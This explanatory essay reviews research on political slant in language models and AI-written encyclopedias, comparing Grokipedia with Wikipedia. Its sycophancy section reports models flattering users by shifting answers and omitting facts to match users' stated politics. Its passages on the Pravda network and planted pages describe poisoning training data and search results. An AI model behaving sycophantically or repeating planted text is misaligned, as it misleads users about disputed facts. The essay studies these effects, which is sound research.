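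One weakness of the study is that each model rated its own descriptions. Two models could write equally favorable accounts of a politician but rate them differently, which would count as a difference in ideology. Having one panel of judges rate all the descriptions would have avoided this.

Buyl and colleagues decline to call any of the models biased, because they think that culture and ideology define neutrality. But an encyclopedia editor only has to judge whether a description matches what reliable sources have published about the person, which the study didn't test. It compared the descriptions with Wikipedia only to check that the model had information about the person and had not confused them with someone else.

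### Why political quizzes can mislead

Many researchers have measured models' politics with multiple-choice quizzes such as the Political Compass Test. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) notes that several of these studies placed models left of center in American terms. It also describes a 2024 critique by Röttger and colleagues, who found that a model's answers could change when a question was slightly reworded or when the model could reply freely instead of choosing an option.

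A forced choice can also make a slight preference look like a firm opinion. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and the system always picks the most likely option, the answer will be "agree" every time, just as it would at 99%. The same model might write a balanced article on the subject, because an article can present both sides.

The problem can remain even when models answer in their own words. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, asked 13 models for their opinions on the Political Compass statements in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. GPT models scored as left-wing in both English and the Pakistani languages, but as libertarian in English and authoritarian in the Pakistani languages. A program had to label every answer as some degree of agreement or disagreement, so even a balanced answer counted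 for one side.

Quizzes have some value. Triedman and Shmatikov also cite research by Moore and colleagues, in which large models gave fairly consistent answers across rewordings and types of question. Ceron and colleagues used 72 versions of each statement and asked each version 30 times, so an odd phrasing is unlikely to have produced their results. But a model that answers quizzes consistently may write differently when asked for an article.

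### What models write by default

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests what models write about political issues, using 2,490,576 prompts built from real conversations with chatbots. The prompts combine 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. For example, the neutral version of one issue is "capitalism" and the positive version is "capitalism being good".

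Röttger and colleagues tested eight models from late 2024 with 1,000 of the writing requests, collecting five responses to each. Another model classified each response on a five-point scale from entirely in favor to entirely against, with a separate category for refusals. The researchers counted a model as having a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral version fell into one category. Every model had one on at least 70% of the issues.

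GPT-4o mini had a clear default stance on 180 issues, but not all of these stances were slanted, because 69 were "neutral." It took a side on the other 111. Some of those stances are unobjectionable, since few people want a balanced essay on a subject like domestic violence. It was usually neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently favored gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

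Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using data from a website where volunteers record their views. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, but the models' texts clearly leaned against it, which put the models further from Republicans than Democrats were.

Röttger and colleagues warn that the 20 issues may not be representative and that their results don't show what causes the slant. A model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it. Voters' opinions also don't determine how much weight a text should give each view.

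The eight models were very similar. They differed most on two questions about Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable to China's political system and more often neutral about its internet restrictions than the American models were.

#### Newer models and the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They gave six models 77 writing tasks in Swedish on each of 107 issues, mostly from popular voting guides, and collected the responses in July and August.

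The newer models differed more in style. OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok 4.3 did so on nine, and on 50 most of its texts gave only one side. DeepSeek's model was mostly one-sided on 38.

The one-sided texts supported whatever the prompt proposed, and the proposals came from both sides of politics, so the texts do not show that a model leans left or right. No model mostly opposed any proposal. On average, the five models other than Grok favored both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a combination few Swedish politicians would support. Their averages were 0.83 and 0.79, respectively, on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favor). The wording of the prompts probably explains this support, since the researchers' example of a neutral prompt, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already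 asks for one side.

Comparing the models avoids much of this problem because they all received the same prompts. Grok scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and 1.92 on repealing the act, so it took the conservative side both times, even though one proposal was liberal and the other conservative. It was also more favorable than the other models to deporting people for minor offenses and to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. These results give some reason to expect a similar lean in Grokipedia, although the tasks did not include writing a Grokipedia article.

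The results for political parties are weaker. All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but Grok was almost as close to the center-right Moderates. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was statistically significantly closer to one party than to another.

The method also favors moderate parties. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each party at −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every issue. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so the closest party would be the one with the mildest positions, whichever way they leaned. This matters most for OpenAI's model, which was neutral on most issues. The researchers have not finished checking the automatic classification against human judgments.

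### Which stage matters more

In the dam example, pretraining gave the flood framing odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, and the reward multiplied those odds by 7.4, so the reward had the larger effect. Researchers would need to test a real model before and after post-training to make the same comparison.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training gives a model its political slant. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 leaned in the same political direction before and after post-training, which suggests that pretraining had already set it. Triedman and Shmatikov describe research by Feng and colleagues in which pretraining on partisan texts changed a model's politics. Triedman and Shmatikov also describe a study by Rozado that found little bias in models before fine-tuning and a leftward lean afterward. Fulay and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which models started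 further to the right and moved left with fine-tuning.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. A model that has had only pretraining often fails to answer questions, because it has learned to continue text and not to follow instructions. Its erratic answers can average out and look neutral even if the texts it learned from lean one way. This makes Rozado's result weaker evidence that pretraining is neutral. It also weakens the evidence from OLMo 3, because the model's positions before post-training are uncertain. That evidence comes from one small model, the only one of Ceron and colleagues' three for which they had data from every stage.

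The similarity of the models in *IssueBench* could come from companies using much of the same web text or from companies training their models to behave in similar ways. In the Swedish results, OpenAI's model and Grok had probably learned from much of the same web text, but only one of them usually wrote balanced texts. Post-training seems the most likely reason for the difference, though the companies may also have filtered their data differently.

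Pretraining probably sets the direction of many leanings, and post-training probably has more influence on whether they appear in the finished text. The balance may differ by subject. On Chinese politics, the experiment with Llama 2 shows that pretraining data can create a leaning, but Chinese models' frequent refusals, described earlier, look more like a result of post-training. AI companies could provide much better evidence by giving the same writing tasks to their models before and after post-training and publishing the results.

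## Slant brought in by the prompt and by retrieved sources

A trained model's account of a dispute can change from one conversation to the next because its input includes the user's prompt and any documents that come with it. Either can make the answer one-sided.

### Four requests about one dam

Suppose four users ask a model about a dispute over flooding between hydrologists and a dam's engineers, and all four answers favor the engineers.

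| What the user does | Prompt | Who is responsible for the slant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks an open question | "How would the dam affect flooding in the valley?" | The model |
| Presupposes one side | "Why will the dam end flooding in the valley?" | Both |
| States an allegiance | "I campaign for the dam. How would it affect flooding in the valley?" | The model |
| Attaches documents from one side | The open question, plus three of the builders' reports | Both |

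Nothing in the open question favors the builders, so the slant must come from the model's training or from a search it ran.

The second user introduced the assumption that the dam will work, but the model is responsible for repeating it as fact. It could have given the engineers' reasons and added that hydrologists dispute them. By contrast, a user who asks for a speech in favor of the dam knows they are getting one side, so a one-sided speech is not a fault unless somebody publishes it as an encyclopedia article.

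The campaigner asks the same question as the first user. A campaigner may need less background, but their allegiance doesn't change what hydrologists have published. To test for this slant, someone can ask the question again as an opponent of the dam and check whether the answer changes its facts or the space it gives each side.

In the fourth case, the right response depends on the task. A summary of the builders' reports should present the builders' views and attribute them to the builders. But this user asked about the dam itself, and may have had no other documents to provide. The model should point out that all three reports come from the builders and, if it can search, look for what others have published.

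### A biased phrase repeated innocently

Suppose the builders advertise the dam as "the Flood Shield" and the local newspapers have adopted the name. A newcomer who knows no other name for it asks, "Should the council pay for the Flood Shield?" The name implies that the dam will stop floods, but the newcomer isn't taking a side.

The model can't determine whether a newcomer or a campaigner wrote the question, but it doesn't need to, because the dam's name isn't evidence about flooding. If the name makes the answer more favorable to the dam, the model is responsible for that slant, even though the advertisers chose the name. The model can still use the name so that the newcomer recognizes the subject, and it doesn't need to lecture them about the wording. If they had only asked when construction would finish, it could give the date.

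In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues tested whether such phrases affect models. They gave ten models pairs of questions on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions in each pair differed only in which side's preferred terms they used. One version asked whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The models answered some questions by multiple choice and others in up to 50 words, and the researchers placed each answer on a five-point scale.

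Every model's answers moved toward the side whose terms the question used, and the average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. The closed models differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, the rate was 20.9% for GPT-6 Luna and no more than 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

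The paired terms aren't perfect synonyms. "Unprovoked" implies something about how the war began, and a model may have been responding to that. The closed models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, so they might do better in ordinary use.

Questions with a built-in premise had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. One was "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?", and its counterpart was about how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits. The figure probably overstates how far the models' positions moved, since an answer that only explained the premise could count as support for it. But pasting that explanation into an article would still make the article one-sided.

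Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives an extreme example of a built-in premise, a prompt that opens an article about the benefits of eating crushed glass. The prompt contains no question that the model could answer with "no". Text that starts this way normally goes on to list benefits, so pretraining favors doing the same, and post-training has to teach the model to object. Few readers would believe the resulting article, but a disputed premise is more likely to mislead them because it sounds reasonable.

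### Agreement with the user's politics

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Post-training is a likely cause, because people may give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also placed short biographies of imaginary users before neutral survey questions, varying the user's politics, race, gender, age and education. Stated politics had by far the largest effect, and the other characteristics made little difference. The gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts. It failed more often when the imaginary user was conservative, which is also unequal treatment.

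An earlier study, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues attribute to Kaur (2025), found that models also move toward the views of a user who supplies political arguments. But a user can influence a model without making an argument. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's stated opinion from that of the user's political identity. They wrote 450 fictional news items, each with evidence for both left-leaning and right-leaning positions, and asked 13 models to comment. Some prompts included the user's opinion, some described the user's political group, and some did both.

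Three models, two of which were also among the 13, then judged by majority vote whether each comment had omitted one side's facts or arguments:

- With no information about the user, 9% of comments did.
- With only the user's political group, 20% did.
- With only the user's opinion, 28% did.
- With both, 39% did.

Models that shifted a lot in response to the user's group tended to shift less in response to the user's stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 reacted strongly to the group but on average moved away from stated opinions. When a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10, matching a stereotype of the user better than what the user had said.

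These rates would probably be lower for a plain request for an article. Fu and colleagues told the models to give an opinion and described the task as analysis for a particular user, which invited the models to tailor their answers to that user. The judges' ratings of political stance correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on a sample of 100 comments).

Sycophancy may also affect the political quizzes described earlier. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three standard questionnaires to six models, and all six models leaned left. When they repeated many of the questions and changed only the asker's stated politics, the scores shifted. If a model associates such questionnaires with progressive researchers, its left-leaning answers might be partly sycophantic, and the quiz would then overstate the left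 lean that a conservative user encounters.

### MillStone

The fourth user's attachments raise a different question, which is how much arguments in the prompt affect a model when the user's question is neutral. Triedman and Shmatikov designed the MillStone benchmark to measure this. They took 107 debates from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopedia Britannica, along with 1,015 human-written arguments for one side or the other. The topics range from gun control to whether golf is a sport.

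A model rewrote each debate as a neutral choice between two positions. The models under test then had to choose one in each of these conditions:

- no arguments in the prompt
- arguments for only one side
- three arguments for one side and one for the other
- equal numbers of arguments for both sides

Triedman and Shmatikov used six wordings of each question, repeated every prompt 15 times, and shuffled the arguments so that their order would not favor a side. Five models completed the whole test, and four more answered only the ten questions on which those five disagreed most.

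Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues are a typical example of how the arguments a model is given can shift its answers. With no arguments, its answers were evenly split. With only arguments for removal, it chose removal every time, and with only arguments against, it opposed removal 97% of the time. With three arguments to one, its answers matched the majority 93% of the time if the majority was for removal, but only 59% of the time if the majority was against.

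The benchmark also gives each model an "open-mindedness" score. If a set of arguments reverses a model's usual answer, the benchmark takes the change in the share of answers supporting the "pro" position and multiplies it by 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a three-to-one majority, or 1 for one-sided arguments. It then adds the results, divides the sum by its maximum of 9, and multiplies by 100. For example, if three-to-one arguments cut a model's support from 67% to 14%, the change is 0.53, which doubles to 1.06 and adds about 12 points to the score for that issue.

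On the full test, average scores ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten disputed questions, Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.6. Even a very changeable model would score far below 100. One that started entirely on one side and switched completely whenever most of the arguments opposed it would score only 33, because arguments for its own side could not reverse its answer.

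Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument changed their stance by more than half. For example, when Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it took a negative view of the law every time. With one favorable argument added, it did so 6.7% of the time.

Other arguments had no effect, or the opposite of the expected one. Arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 3.1 8B 12 percentage points more likely to support the ban. Claude Opus 4 refused 83% of requests to take a position on gun control, but stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Attached documents can therefore lead a model to take positions that its developer probably meant it to avoid.

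A model should revise its account when it receives good evidence, so changing a stance isn't always a fault. Triedman and Shmatikov take no position on how open-minded a model ought to be. The danger for a reference work is that the number of arguments in a prompt may be unrelated to their standing in reliable sources. MillStone also forces a choice that an article wouldn't have to make, and the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. Its results are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of its size today.

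### How retrieval can introduce a slant

With retrieval, the system, not the user, chooses the documents. But ChatGPT answered most questions from free, logged-out users without searching, according to *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026). When a system does search, slant can enter at four steps.

1. The system turns the request into search queries. "Dam flood protection benefits" will find different pages from "dam flooding study", so a leading question can become a leading query. The language of the query matters too, as the citations of state-controlled news outlets showed.
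2. A search program ranks the documents it finds, mostly by relevance, though it may also consider credibility and date. A press release can be highly relevant because it uses the same words as the query. Triedman and Shmatikov cite research by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding statistics and quotations to a text raised its rank in AI-powered search.
3. The system selects a few documents or passages to give the model. A reliable page that ranks just below the cutoff has no influence on the answer.
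4. The model summarizes what it received and may leave out minority views. The order of the documents can also matter. Triedman and Shmatikov cite work by Su and colleagues in which larger models favored evidence that came later in the prompt.

Small preferences at each step can compound into a large slant. Suppose the web has equal numbers of equally good pages for and against the dam, but the query, the ranking and the selection each make a favorable page 1.5 times as likely to get through as an unfavorable one. The odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, so about 77% of the pages that reach the model will be favorable.

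Users can't see most of these choices, and companies can change them without notice. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by as much as 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. Lower Google rankings can't explain the drop, but a change in how ChatGPT selects sources might. Southern found that government health sites, regulators and research sites had risen among ChatGPT's most-cited sources in the United States, while sites that explain topics to general readers had fallen. This shift may make many answers more reliable, but in a dispute over a dam that a government agency is building, it could also give the agency's side more weight.

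### AI-written text as a source for AI

Retrieval can also supply a model with text that another model wrote, which can lead to circular sourcing. Suppose Grok puts an unsupported sentence about a dam in a Grokipedia article. A chatbot repeats the sentence and cites Grokipedia, a blogger copies the chatbot's answer, and Grok later finds the blog and adds it as a reference. The sentence now seems to have several sources, although nobody has checked it.

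Chatbots don't have to follow the rule on Wikipedia's information page that is meant to keep out slant from AI-written sources. Under that rule, AI-written works are unreliable unless a reliable outlet published them with rigorous oversight and Wikipedia editors can verify that the outlet checked them for accuracy.

In January 2026, *The Guardian* found that GPT-5.2 was citing Grokipedia. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, it did so on topics including the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and the British historian Richard Evans, who has reported several false statements in Grokipedia's article about him. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reported that Grokipedia's content also appeared in Claude's answers. The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*,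 found that Google's and Microsoft's AI products and Perplexity cited Grokipedia too, but described it as a minor source overall.

The most widely repeated count of Grokipedia citations by AI systems is about 356,000 as of March 2026. The count comes from *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), which gives 356,200 citations for Grokipedia and 24,914,778 for Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited Grokipedia most often. The Lawfare article *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) repeats the count and credits it to the marketing software company Ahrefs.

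Ahrefs counted citations only in its own collection of AI prompts and answers, so the total for all AI systems is unknown. The counts are more useful for comparing the two encyclopedias. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia but an estimated 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines. Grokipedia therefore reached people through chatbots far more than would be expected from its own readership.

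An answer that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may seem to have two independent sources when it has only one, because Grok adapted many Grokipedia articles from Wikipedia. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same topics and scored how similar they were in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match. These pairs averaged 0.79, while pairs on different topics averaged about 0.62.

A chatbot that uses Grokipedia as a source can pass on its slant where the site differs from Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on the two sites. A program rated whether each sentence seemed to come from a supporter of conservatives or of liberals. Grokipedia's biography seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of the Democrats. The politicians' voting records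 explained this difference. Grokipedia's biographies were further right than Wikipedia's for the politicians with the most conservative records and further left for those with the most liberal. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the program can't distinguish support for a politician from a description of the politician's positions.

A chatbot can also repeat outdated text from Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia's article on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's stock market launch in June, because updates had stopped in April.

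An analyst quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* said that ChatGPT and Google's AI search products began recommending Grokipedia less in late January and early February 2026, when it also became less visible in ordinary Google results. The timing suggests that search rankings affect which AI-written pages chatbots cite, although Crowe's report shows that rankings and citations don't always rise and fall together.

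### Text planted for models

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get them into models' training data than to reach human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. In 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of responses.

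That result doesn't show how much the flood of articles affected chatbots' answers. Auditors who ask about a network's false stories will find them more often than ordinary users do. A chatbot could also have learned the same story from Russian state media or from people discussing it. To isolate the network's effect, researchers would need to compare a model's answers with and without the network's pages in its training data or search results.

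The network's effect through training is hard to estimate because its articles are spread over several languages and developers may filter many of them out. TildeOpen's developers blocked the network's domains, along with others under European Union sanctions. Such a block would miss copies of the articles on other sites, as it would with Chinese state media.

Planted text can affect answers more quickly through retrieval, because a page can have an effect as soon as a search finds it. This is more likely on obscure subjects than on those covered by thousands of reliable sources, where a planted page has little chance of changing the answer. Chatbots have tended to cite Grokipedia for obscure and highly specific questions. MillStone's results suggest that one page with a persuasive argument could be enough to sway the answer to such a question.

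Grokipedia gave people another way to plant text, since readers could suggest changes to its articles. DiResta and Robertson report that in the early months Grok typically decided on a suggestion within about three minutes, and that some suggestions were attempts to slant articles politically. If Grok accepted one of these, a chatbot could repeat it and cite an encyclopedia instead of the person who suggested it.

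Companies have a commercial reason to write for models too, and Triedman and Shmatikov expect this to work. The dam's builders wouldn't need to publish anything false. If they put up a few pages full of statistics and quotations before anyone else wrote about the dam, a chatbot's search might find only those pages.

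## How slant can be measured when every judge has a leaning

To find out whether the builders' pages had slanted a chatbot's answers, a researcher would have to compare the answers with an article, expert or model that could itself be slanted. Some researchers argue that no text can be politically neutral, which would seem to leave nothing neutral to measure slant against.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

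Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument that AI cannot achieve it has six premises:

1. Every response to a political topic takes some kind of position. Even the ideal of neutrality favors certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point. Moderate views lie between left and right, but they are a political position too.
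3. Silence isn't neutral, because doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that a text is neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and its writer's intentions are hidden.
5. Models learn from texts and ratings that contain people's biases.
6. A model's output varies, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

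Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. A developer can make the whole system treat all users alike, make it mirror each user's politics, or publish its known leanings. The eighth way is to have many systems on the market that lean in different directions.

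Each method has a drawback. Refusing to answer favors neither side, but it may keep people from learning their rights. A system that mirrors its users gives them what they want and may reinforce their biases. Presenting every reasonable view can create false balance by making a weak view look as credible as a strong one.

The argument is weaker against Wikipedia's standard than against neutrality in general. Premise 1 applies, because the standard favors published, checked sources over rumor and personal conviction. But an encyclopedia's editors can state that preference openly, and Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who share certain values. Premise 2 is irrelevant to due weight, which doesn't require a midpoint between two camps. Premise 3 is a good reason to include the farmers in the article about the dam, but not to give up on covering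 both sides in proportion. Premise 4 is too strong, since an editor can compare an article with its sources without knowing what the writer intended or how readers will vote. Premises 5 and 6 are reasons to expect faults and to check many texts.

Anyone who checks a text for slant has leanings too, but a biased judge can still make a useful comparison if the bias affects both texts equally. Suppose a judge scores articles from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right) and always adds 0.3. Two articles that deserve 0.1 and 0.6 will get 0.4 and 0.9. Both scores are too high, but the gap between them is still the correct 0.5. If the judge adds 0.3 only to the first article, perhaps because of its style, the measured gap shrinks to 0.2.

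### Comparing biographies on two encyclopedias

One way to measure slant is to compare a text with another on the same subject. Johnson and colleagues warn that there is no neutral body of knowledge to compare Wikipedia with. Many other online encyclopedias either copy Wikipedia or deliberately take a different viewpoint, so finding a difference may be trivial.

Koch and Posztos tried to find out what kind of difference there is between Wikipedia and Grokipedia. In February 2026, they downloaded both encyclopedias' biographies of 1,162 American politicians, and in November they did so again and added 452 more. They ran every sentence of at least five words through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It estimated the probability that the sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. They then calculated each biography's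 lean:

lean = average probability of a conservative author − average probability of a liberal author

The shift is the Grokipedia biography's lean minus the Wikipedia biography's lean, so a positive shift means that Grokipedia's version reads as more conservative.

One example is Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 that bans abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report this, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author was conservative at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. DeWine's whole biography had a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, which is typical for a Republican.

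In the February data, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia, and the average shift was 0.126. Among the 590 Democratic biographies, 53% were further right, but the average shift was only 0.001. The average was also close to zero, at 0.002, for all 98,013 people whose biographies Koch and Posztos matched on the two sites. Grokipedia therefore doesn't make everyone's biography sound more conservative. Its partial rewrite in March also made little difference, since the average shifts in November were 0.125 for the same Republicans and 0.000 for the same Democrats.

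To explain the difference between the parties, Koch and Posztos used a score that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. It runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative, and 1,022 of the politicians had one. Lean rose with this score on both encyclopedias, by 0.210 per point on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia, or about twice as steeply. The best-fitting line for the shift was:

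shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

This gives a shift of 0.18 to the right for a Republican with a score of 0.5, and about 0.05 to the left for a Democrat with a score of −0.5. The line crosses zero at a score of about −0.3. Some Democrats are on each side of that point, so their shifts average out to almost zero.

Koch and Posztos describe this as stretching the political spectrum rather than favoring a party. That fairly describes the slope, but the formula also has a constant, which would make a politician with a score of 0 read 0.067 further right on Grokipedia. Grokipedia therefore both stretched the spectrum and moved it to the right relative to Wikipedia.

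They also checked some other explanations. The slope was still about twice as steep among pairs of similar length, so Grokipedia's longer articles don't explain the result. They found no sign that Grokipedia favored candidates Musk had backed. The average shift was 0.172 for 27 Republicans in races where his political fund spent at least $100,000, and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. With so few candidates, the test could rule out only a large effect.

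The main weakness, mentioned earlier, is that the classifier can't distinguish support from description. Koch and Posztos point out that lean rises with voting record even on Wikipedia, which suggests that the classifier responds to the positions an article describes. Suppose, as an invented example, that Wikipedia has 10 sentences on a senator's conservative record and 30 on the rest of the senator's life, while Grokipedia has 20 of each, and neither uses a partisan word. If every sentence about the record has a lean of 0.4 and the others have none, the average lean is 0.1 for Wikipedia and 0.2 for Grokipedia.

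The DeWine sentence suggests that wording explains part of the shift, since "pro-life" is the anti-abortion movement's own term. Finding out how much it explains would require reading and labeling a sample of the sentences. That would also help explain why, in Democrats' biographies, the probabilities of a conservative author and of a liberal author both rose by about 0.04. Grokipedia may have added both conservatives' criticism and liberals' praise, or it may just have written more about politics.

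### Wikipedia's own slant

Even with a perfect classifier, this comparison couldn't show which encyclopedia is closer to due weight, because Wikipedia may be slanted too. Researchers have tested Wikipedia for slant in several ways.

Greenstein and Zhu counted phrases that one party's politicians use much more often than the other's. For example, American Republicans often say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". Johnson and colleagues report that, by this measure, the bias in Wikipedia's coverage of American politics fell steadily over its first ten years. Much of the improvement came from new articles that filled gaps, rather than changes to existing ones. The method misses a lot, since 60% of the articles on American politics contained none of the phrases. An article can also use both parties' phrases equally and still leave out a scandal.

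Greenstein and Zhu also compared Wikipedia with the expert-written *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The two encyclopedias covered American politics differently largely because Wikipedia had longer articles and a wider range of topics, not because of its tone. Koch and Posztos cite this comparison as finding that Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased.

A 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, is more critical. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* summarizes it as finding that Wikipedia has a mild to moderate tendency to associate public figures on the right with more negative sentiment than those on the left. Wikipedia's critics allege this kind of slant, but sentiment alone can't show that the editors caused it. If reliable sources reported more misconduct by the right-leaning figures in the sample, faithful articles about them would be more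 negative. The articles would also be more negative if the press treated those figures unfairly and editors summarized the coverage accurately. Researchers could distinguish these causes by comparing each article with the sources it cites, which is one of the few uses of sentiment analysis that Johnson and colleagues recommend.

Editors' politics are also an unreliable guide to an article's slant. Johnson and colleagues cite research by Shi and colleagues, who surveyed editors about their politics and found that groups with mixed views had more constructive debates and wrote better articles. The survey had only 118 responses. Editors' choice of topics was only weakly related to their ideology, so someone who mostly edits articles on Republicans may not be a Republican.

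Taken together, this work makes it plausible that Wikipedia's political coverage has a modest leftward slant, at least for the United States. It doesn't show how much of that slant would disappear if every editor followed the sources perfectly.

### A panel of AI judges

Researchers can avoid treating Wikipedia as the baseline by having models rate each article separately against a definition of neutrality. For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, researchers at Ghent University collected 1,394 pairs of articles on people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They chose Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5, and Grok 4 as judges, partly because earlier studies had found different political tendencies in them. Grok 4 comes from the family of models that writes Grokipedia.

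Each judge read one article at a time and rated it from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in favor), with 0 meaning neutral. The prompt defined neutrality in terms taken from Wikipedia's policy. That definition could have favored Wikipedia, so the researchers removed it and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs. About 86% of the ratings did not change.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference (percentage points) |
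| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. These averages depend heavily on the choice of judges. Across both sites, Claude rated only 25% of articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. Without Claude, the averages would fall to about 24% for Grokipedia and 18% for Wikipedia. So the study doesn't establish what share of either encyclopedia is biased. All the judges gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, although their ratings were usually within one point of each other.

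The ranking of the two encyclopedias is more reliable than the percentages. Each judge rated both sites, so its strictness applied to both, and all four found Grokipedia less neutral. The judges could still share an error that affects only one site. Wikipedia is in the training data of most commercial models, so all four may have learned to associate its style with neutrality. Grokipedia's articles also tend to be longer, which gives a judge more chances to find bias.

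The researchers argue that Grok's ratings show the bias is in the articles, not the judges. The ratings are evidence against the possibility that judges simply prefer text like their own. But the judges could still share a preference for Wikipedia's style, and Grok rated the two sites closer together than the other three judges did.

Another result is harder to explain by style or strictness. The researchers gave each politician the scores that experts had assigned to the politician's party on nine scales, including economic policy and LGBT equality, then estimated how the ratings changed with each score while holding the other eight constant. On Grokipedia, ratings were 0.22 points more favorable for each standard deviation further right on economic policy, and about 0.10 points less favorable for each standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality. On Wikipedia, ratings did not change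 significantly with the economic score, but were 0.08 points more favorable for each standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality.

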